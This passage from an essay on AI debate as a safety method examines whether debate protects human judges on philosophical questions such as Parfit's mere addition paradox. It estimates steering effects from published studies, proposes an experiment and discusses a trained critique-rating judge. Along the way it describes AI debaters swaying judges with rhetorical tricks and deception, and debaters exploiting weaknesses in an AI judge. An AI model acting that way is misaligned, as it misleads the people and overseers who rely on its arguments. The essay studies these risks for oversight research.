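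The woman has accepted the distinction between creating one extra being and replacing a happier population with billions of barely good lives. The opposing debater replies with a version of the philosopher Derek Parfit's mere addition paradox. It starts with a million people whose lives are each worth 100 units of wellbeing. A billion more people, with lives worth 1 unit each, are then added without affecting the original million. By her own reasoning, this replaces nobody and makes nothing worse. Next, everyone's wellbeing changes to 2. This seems better, because the total rises from 1.1 billion units to about 2 billion and everyone is equal. But she has now exchanged a million excellent lives for about a billion barely good ones.

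If the conclusion is false, something in the argument must be wrong, so in one sense the first premise holds. But that doesn't mean anyone can show the woman what is wrong. She could deny that adding good lives is harmless, or that equality and a higher total can justify the loss to the original million. She could also deny that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second better than a third, the first must be better than the third. Philosophers have defended all these replies, and others have accepted the conclusion. Each reply gives up something that many people find obvious, whereas rejecting a false claim about when a passport will arrive doesn't require that.

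A bad position may also contain no faulty step. Someone who cares only about people in her own country could reason consistently from that starting point. An opponent could attack it but would have no contradiction to point to.

The second premise seems more likely to hold for this paradox than for new arguments, because philosophers have discussed the paradox for decades and a capable AI system will know the replies. The designers of debate protocols worry about obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with any realistic amount of computing. Even an opponent who knows every reply has an incentive to use the one the judge is most likely to accept, whether or not it is correct.

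Whether the third premise holds depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a debater says that a life is "worth living" because the being would not want to die, and later says that creating a life "worth living" does the being a favour. Once the opponent points out that these are different claims, the woman can see that the second doesn't follow from the first. The safety case sketch mentions this kind of error, because a judge who sees each part of an argument separately may not notice that a word has changed its meaning between them.

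But when the opponent says that equality can't justify what the original million lose, the judge has nothing similar to check. She might agree when she imagines a person falling from 100 to 2, then change her mind when she imagines a billion people rising from 1 to 2.

Another commenter on the safety case expected highly capable debaters to compete to sway the judge instead of explaining difficult truths to her. One of the sketch's authors was also unsure, but thought recursive debate would help. In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into smaller ones and argue about those, so a debater can lose on a single inconsistency and can't hide it among many claims. That would help with the two meanings of "worth living", but much less with the mere addition paradox, which is already broken into short steps, each of which many people accept.

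So we should expect debate to also work on philosophical mistakes that a judge can see for herself once someone points them out. The argument gives much less reason to expect debate to correct mistaken starting points or a tendency to give some considerations too much weight.

### Equal debaters and a shared bias

If we could score arguments on merit, the better argument about the barely good life might deserve 7 points and the worse one 6. But if all the judges shared a bias that added 2 points to the worse argument, perhaps because its conclusion is more comfortable, it would win 8 to 7.

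The wrong answer still wins when the debaters are equally skilled. If skill adds 3 points to each argument, the judges see 11 points for the wrong answer and 10 for the right one. Swapping the debaters doesn't change the verdict either, so the steering effect is zero even though the verdict is always wrong. In this example, debate stops whoever chooses the speaker from influencing the verdict, but its verdicts are less accurate than those of a judge who believes every consultant.

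More judges make things worse. Suppose each judge's view of the gap between the arguments also contains an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. If n judges average their scores, the better argument wins with probability

Φ(−√n/2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives 31 per cent for one judge, 16 per cent for four and 0.6 per cent for twenty-five. Averaging removes the random errors, which were the only reason the better argument ever won.

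The opponent could still change the result by reducing the bias to less than 1 point. Irving and Askell suspected a similar threshold, above which people correct themselves enough for debate to help. The opponent might reduce the bias enough by saying that the other conclusion is attractive only because it is comfortable, or might merely annoy the judge.

The example also depends on the assumption that the extra 2 points are a bias. If the question has no answer beyond what the woman would conclude on reflection, the points might express something she really cares about. They would be a bias only if she would stop giving them weight after thinking about it.

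### Who chooses the two answers

Whoever sets up a debate can also steer it by choosing which two answers compete. Suppose that of 100 judges, 40 think creating the barely good life is wrong, 36 think it is permissible but no better than not creating it, and 24 think it is good. Suppose also that none of them changes her mind during the debate.

| Answers in the debate | Votes for "wrong" | Votes for the other answer |
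|---|---|---|
| Wrong, or a good thing to do | 58 | 42 |
| Wrong, or permissible but no better | 40 | 60 |

In the first debate, the 36 judges in the middle have to choose an answer they don't hold, and are assumed in the table to split evenly. In the second, the 24 judges who think creating the being is good choose "permissible" as the answer nearest their view. "Wrong" wins the first debate but loses the second.

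Giving each side the stronger debater in turn wouldn't reveal this, because the steering effect could be zero in both debates. The developer could let judges reject both answers, or run debates between several pairs of answers and look for conflicting results. Irving's proposal that a protocol should be able to report uncertainty would help a little, since a judge could then express dissatisfaction with the choices.

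### Recognising good philosophy

Bentham's Bulldog, a pseudonymous author, is more hopeful in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought. The essay is about AI systems that do philosophy themselves. Its author sees perhaps a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. Two of the essay's arguments are also relevant to debate.

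The first is that recognising good philosophy is easier than producing it. Many people who could never write like Parfit can tell that his work is very good. Bentham's Bulldog suggests using this ability to improve AI systems in stages. Philosophers would grade the systems on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agreed with the conclusions. The developer would use the grades to produce systems slightly better than the philosophers, and those systems would grade the next generation.

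This gives some support to the third premise of the transfer argument, because a debate judge only has to recognize that the distinction between the two meanings of "worth living" is a good one, not invent it. Serious philosophers also once believed in logical positivism, the view that a statement has meaning only if it is true by definition or evidence could verify it. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it plausible that philosophers now know this view is false. If that's right, people can give up bad philosophical ideas even if, as Dai claims, they are hard to talk out of them. But no AI system was trying to keep philosophers persuaded of logical positivism.

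However, people who agree that Parfit argued brilliantly disagree about whether he was right. Grading the quality of reasoning doesn't settle that disagreement, but a debate judge still has to pick an answer. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ideal Kantian philosopher might be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, in which case the ladder would produce excellent philosophers who still disagreed. The ability to recognise quality might also stop improving at some level.

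Quality may also be harder to recognise in work that a system has optimised to look good. Parfit wrote to convince his readers, but he didn't test millions of drafts on them and keep the ones they admired most.

Bentham's Bulldog also expects progress to be fast, because philosophy needs few physical experiments. AI systems might produce arguments very quickly, but if human judges give the verdicts, they still have to read and think at human speed, which is the part Dai considers slow.

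### Methods that work on checkable questions

The essay's second argument relies on a proposal by Carl Shulman. A developer would train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might trust intuitions about particular cases, while another might put more weight on simple theories. The developer would test the systems in subjects where people can check the answers, such as mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the one that did best about philosophy.

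A developer could choose between debate protocols in the same way, and researchers who test debate on stories and scientific claims hope for roughly this. If a protocol fails because judges overlook contradictions or reward padding, those tests should reveal it, and the same weakness would probably matter in ethics.

But a protocol can succeed for reasons that don't carry over to philosophy. In the reading-comprehension debates, a judge could do well by trusting the side with the best quotations, which would be little help on a question about barely good lives. Two ways of reasoning might also do equally well in physics and still disagree about ethics, and the developer would then have no basis for choosing between them. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that reaching the right moral view may require the right initial intuitions, and that careful reasoning may only make someone's mistaken beliefs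 more consistent.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, explain why this is difficult to test. They discuss AI systems that do safety research, focusing on "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. A developer can train on easier tasks and hope the ability carries over, but can't directly measure whether it has without being able to evaluate the harder task. Philosophical questions seem to fit this description well, so a developer whose protocol scores highly on detective stories needs some further reason to trust it on ethics.

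Irving co-wrote the paper a year after defending debate against Dai. He had already agreed that human error was a serious problem, so the paper doesn't reverse his position. But Bowkis and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate and similar methods work for the tasks they describe. Breaking a hard question into smaller ones helps only if people can judge the smaller ones more reliably, and some of them will still require judgments on which experts disagree. Bowkis and colleagues also expect training on human approval to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.

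### Five examples, one intuition

Bowkis and colleagues raise a further problem with combining evidence. In their example, ten papers each provide evidence that an AI system is safe, but all ten rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Anyone who counts them as ten independent findings will be far too confident. The reviewers may also share biases. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols, including debate, don't deal satisfactorily with such correlated evidence.

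A philosophical debate could easily go wrong in the same way. Suppose a debater describes five different creators who could each have made a flourishing being but made a barely good one instead. The woman disapproves of all five. She treats each reaction as four times as likely if creating such a being is wrong as if it is permissible. Starting from even odds, five independent reactions would give odds of 1,024 to 1 (4⁵), or a probability of about 99.9 per cent. But if all five reactions come from one intuition, that a creator should not choose the worse of two options, together they justify odds of only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent.

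An opponent could be very useful here, because a single advocate has no reason to mention that the five examples are really one, while an opponent would want the woman to notice. She can test the claim by imagining a creator who had no better option and seeing whether her disapproval disappears. If it only weakens, the examples partly overlap, and her confidence should be somewhere between 80 and 99.9 per cent. One debater will argue for the top of that range and the other for the bottom, and she will have to use her judgment to choose a figure.

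## How to measure protection when no answer is known

A researcher can learn a good deal about how the woman reached her verdict on the barely good life, even though nobody can mark it right or wrong. The simplest check is to swap something that shouldn't matter, such as which side speaks first or which side has the better debater, and see how many verdicts change. The steering effect S measures this. AISI wants more experiments of this kind with people. Methods like debate work only if small changes in the input don't drastically change the result, and AISI thinks researchers may not be able to prove this mathematically.

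But verdicts can become more stable without becoming better. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model to argue about 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and earned a reward for the ones it preferred. On a separate set of ambiguous dilemmas, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of cases before training and 6.6 per cent after. Yet its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable from five options fell from 56.5 to 53.4 per cent. On posts about everyday quarrels, it sided with whichever party told the story in 44 per cent of cases, compared with 45 per cent before training.

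Testing only the order of the options would have made this model look much improved, although whoever told the story could still steer it about as easily as before. Researchers therefore need a separate swap to test each kind of advantage.

Another check is whether separate panels agree. If two panels watch the same debate and often reach different verdicts, many of the verdicts depend on chance. Giving each panel a different debate on the same question would be a harder test, because the verdict could then also depend on which arguments the debaters happened to find.

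Researchers can also ask the judges again several weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of an AI persuader's effect on opinions faded within months. But an effect can fade even if the arguments behind it were good. The woman may forget the distinction between creating one extra being and replacing a happier population, and return to her earlier opinion. And if Dai is right that people are hard to talk out of bad arguments, the effects of some bad arguments will last.

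Judges who share a bias can pass all three checks. If they all find one conclusion more comfortable, they may choose it whoever argues for it, agree with another panel and still believe it a month later. Agreement can even rise as verdicts get worse. In the earlier example of a bias worth 2 points, two panels of four judges would agree 73 per cent of the time and two panels of twenty-five about 99 per cent of the time, but the larger panels would nearly always agree on the wrong answer. Agreement is better evidence that the verdict is right if the panels probably have different biases, for example because they were recruited from different religious traditions, though it could still come from a bias that almost everyone has.

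### Planting a flaw

A researcher can get around part of this problem by putting a known flaw into an argument and checking whether judges find it. For example, one version of a speech might use "worth living" in two senses, and another in only one. Some judges have to read the sound version, because otherwise a panel that distrusted every argument would get a perfect score. The detective-story debates suggest that people would find it hard to spot the flaw. In the manipulated debates, Liu and colleagues found that only 30 per cent of judges could say which side had used a trick, and 11 per cent could say what kind.

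The researcher can also plant the same flaw in the argument for either side. Suppose judges catch it 70 per cent of the time in the argument against creating the being, but only 40 per cent in the argument that creating it is permissible. They are probably less strict with arguments for the second conclusion, and the researcher can see this without knowing which conclusion is true.

This wouldn't catch every bias. Judges might notice both flaws equally well and still give too much weight to equality, for example. Researchers can't plant a mistaken moral starting point the way they can plant an ambiguity, because people disagree about which starting points are mistaken, while everyone will agree that an ambiguity is a flaw once they see it.

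### Two steering effects from published results

Published results allow rough estimates of S for both protocols. Michael and colleagues report that judges were right in 74 per cent of the consultancies with human consultants. Consultants defending the wrong answer deceived judges 40 per cent of the time, so judges were right in the other 60 per cent of those cases. If half the consultants defended the right answer, judges must have been right 88 per cent of the time with them, since (88 + 60)/2 = 74. The steering effect is therefore 88 − 60 = 28 points.

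The assignments were random, so the split may not have been exactly even. If 53 of the 96 consultants were assigned the wrong answer, S would be about 31 points, and if 43 were, about 25.

In the table, A is the right answer in the first two rows and the side that spoke first in the third.

| Experiment | Advantage | Chose A when A had it | Chose A when B had it | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human consultants | Being the only speaker | 88% | 60% | 28 points |
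| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 consultants | Being the only speaker | 74% | 87% | −13 points |
| Liu and colleagues, debates | A rhetorical trick | 67% | 50% | 17 points |

Liu and colleagues report a shift of 8.6 points, which is half of S, so the third row doubles it. The negative figure means that judges were less likely to choose an answer when GPT-4 argued for it. This may be chance, since there were only 76 consultancies. If the effect is real, someone could still steer judges toward a verdict by having GPT-4 argue for the other side. Protection therefore means an S close to zero, since a large negative value is as bad as a large positive one.

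The first and third rows don't establish that debate reduces steering by more than a third, because the advantages differ. In the consultancies only one side spoke, while in the debates both sides spoke and one used a trick. Nobody measured how far the same tricks would have moved judges who heard no opponent. The tasks also differed, since the consultancy judges could ask questions and see verified quotations, while the detective-story judges could do neither. The samples are also small, with rough 95 per cent intervals of 11 to 45 points for the human consultancies and 6 to 28 points for the tricks.

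### The missing experiment

A fair comparison of debate and consultancy would use the same questions, the same kind of judge and the same advantage in both. The nearest template is Carro and colleagues' experiment on scientific claims. They gave each judge a single debate or consultancy and recorded verdicts before and after it. They also prepared two versions of every debate, swapping the positions of the two sides' arguments. A philosophical version could work as follows.

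1. Researchers choose 80 questions, each with two opposing answers, and run a pilot to remove any on which nearly everyone already agrees.
2. Each judge receives one question and gives a verdict with a level of confidence.
3. The researchers randomly assign her to consultancy or debate, and randomly choose which answer gets the advantage.
4. In consultancy, a strong AI advocate argues for that answer alone. In debate, the same advocate argues for it against a weaker opponent, in random speaking order.
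5. The judge gives a second verdict immediately afterwards and a third several weeks later.

The result will depend on how weak the opponent is. If the debaters were identical, there would be no advantage to swap, and S would be close to zero however gullible the judges were. If the opponent were very weak, the debate would be little better than a consultancy. One reasonable choice is to use the same model on both sides, but let the favoured debater submit the most persuasive of sixteen drafts, as Khan and colleagues' debaters did, while its opponent submits its first draft. Repeating the experiment with larger and smaller gaps between the debaters would show how good an opponent has to be to protect the judges.

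### How many judges it would take

The experiment has four cells, because each of the two protocols gives the advantage to each of the two answers. The quantity of interest is the fall in steering,

d = S(consultancy) − S(debate),

which combines four proportions, one from each cell. With n judges in a cell, the variance of a proportion is at most 1/(4n), so the variance of d is at most 1/n and its standard error at most 1/√n. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall with the usual two-sided 5 per cent test, the fall has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). This gives

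n = (2.8/d)².

Suppose consultancy steers verdicts by 28 percentage points and debate halves this to 14. Then the fall to be detected, d, is 0.14, and n is 20², or 400 judges per cell and 1,600 in all. By the same formula, an experiment with 507 participants, the number Carro and colleagues recruited, could reliably detect only a fall of about 25 points or more.

The figure of 1,600 depends on several assumptions:

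- Consultancy steers philosophical verdicts as much as it steered verdicts on the science-fiction stories. If it steers them by only 14 points and debate halves that, the experiment needs 1,600 judges per cell, or 6,400 in all.
- Debate helps about equally on every question. If the fall varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, the chance of detecting it drops from 80 per cent to about 72 with 80 questions, and to about 55 with 20 questions.
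- Each judge gives one independent verdict, without discussing it with the others.
- Everyone finishes. If 30 per cent of judges ignore the follow-up, the researchers need about 2,300 people at the start to have 400 per cell at the end.

The researchers could run the experiment with fewer judges by using each judge's first verdict to explain some of the variation in the final ones. If first and final verdicts have a correlation of 0.5, about 300 judges per cell would be enough. Asking for a first verdict might make judges less willing to change it, so it would be sensible to skip that question for a random group and see whether they are easier to persuade.

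The delayed verdicts are a bigger problem. If steering faded as much as the opinion changes that Hackenburg and colleagues followed for five to ten months, its effect would shrink from 28 points to about 4. Detecting a fall from 4 points to 2 would take 19,600 judges per cell. More of the effect may remain after three or four weeks, but the researchers should probably treat a follow-up at that point as a secondary result.

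S could also fall merely because debate left judges' original opinions unchanged. The first verdicts show who changed their mind but not whether they had a good reason to. To judge that, the researchers need a way to tell good reasons from bad ones.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people who disagree about a philosophical conclusion can often agree about whether a particular objection is any good. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected short positions on ethics, philosophy of mind, decision theory, politics and AI safety, and critiques of each, and had experts rate the critiques.

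One position is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". This objection fails because the premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her. Three experts gave the objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. A better critic objects to the second premise, since anyone who says that all her beliefs are true has already endorsed her moral ones. The experts gave this objection 0.95, 1 and 1.

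The positions came from books, blogs, volunteers' philosophy coursework and other sources, and AI models wrote about half the critiques. The researchers deliberately included critiques on which the best AI judges disagreed. Except in some early ratings, raters could not see who had written a critique, though they could often guess when it was a model. Rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. Raters scored each critique on seven scales, including how central its target was to the position and how far it refuted that target. The product of those two scores estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, so 0.25 means about a quarter. A team at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research created the dataset, which now contains 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to Epoch AI.

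To see how far experts agree, Cooper and colleagues had four people independently rate the same 52 critiques, and two more rate some of them. The raters then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, with instructions not to change a score merely because others disagreed. On a measure that combines the scales and runs from 0 to 1, their first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater. After the discussion, the differences were 0.06 to 0.07. Some of that convergence may still be due to social pressure. More encouragingly, raters with opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was true largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

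Three large disagreements between raters remained after discussion, and one is directly relevant to the woman's question. The position being criticized was that a lack of money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can. The critic imagined one person born without legs and another whose government had removed their legs at birth, and found it strange to call only the second unfree to walk. The raters' overall scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending largely on how compelling they found the comparison. Arguments about barely good lives depend heavily on imagined cases like this one, so expert ratings may be least reliable for the arguments the woman most needs help with.

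The ratings also come from very few people. In the 2025 version, Emery Cooper had made 946 of the 1,458 ratings. A bias shared by this small group would affect the ratings, just as a bias shared by a panel affects its verdicts.

Still, the ratings could be used to test whether judges respond to the content of a critique, which S can't measure. In the debates, the researchers could have the opponent make a highly rated critique to some judges and a poorly rated one to others. If the good critique changes the minds of 30 per cent of judges and the poor one 10 per cent, the judges are responding to what the critic said. If both change 20 per cent, the judges may be reacting only to the fact that somebody objected. If neither changes any minds, a steering effect of zero is not evidence that the critiques protected the judges.

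### An AI judge trained on the ratings

Experts could not rate every argument from thousands of new debates, but a model might. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B on the expert ratings to score a critique with a single digit. The team tested the model on critiques held out from training, across five splits of the data. Their measure compares pairs of critiques of the same position. If the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, its error is the gap between the two expert scores, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one counts far more than swapping two of similar quality.

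Training reduced the error in all five divisions and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In the one division where the team trained longer, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076 after three passes through the data and to 0.053 after twelve. For comparison, random scores had an error of 0.173 on the version of the dataset that Cooper and colleagues tested.

Most of the improvement came from rejecting weak critiques that AI models had written. Of the 58 model-written critiques in one division that the expert had scored at 0.1 or below, the original model scored 29 per cent at 0.9 or above, while the trained model scored none that high. The trained model could have learned to recognise bad reasoning, or just to give low scores to the way AI models write. To test this, the team reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage. It also did better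 on Mandarin translations in three of the five divisions but worse in the other two. So it wasn't relying only on memorised phrases, but it could still be using some other cue that rewording doesn't remove.

The team expects that debaters trained to score well with this judge would find weaknesses in it. The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gives another reason for caution. Their judge agreed with people 93 per cent of the time when the people clearly preferred one of two arguments and the judge gave a consistent answer. The model they trained with that judge still became worse at choosing the morals of fables.

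The trained judge is more useful for measurement, as long as researchers don't use it to train the debaters. They could have it score every argument in the missing experiment and ask experts to rate a random sample of the same arguments without seeing its scores. If the judge rates the winning arguments much more highly than the experts do, the debaters have probably found something other than good reasoning that appeals to both human and AI judges.
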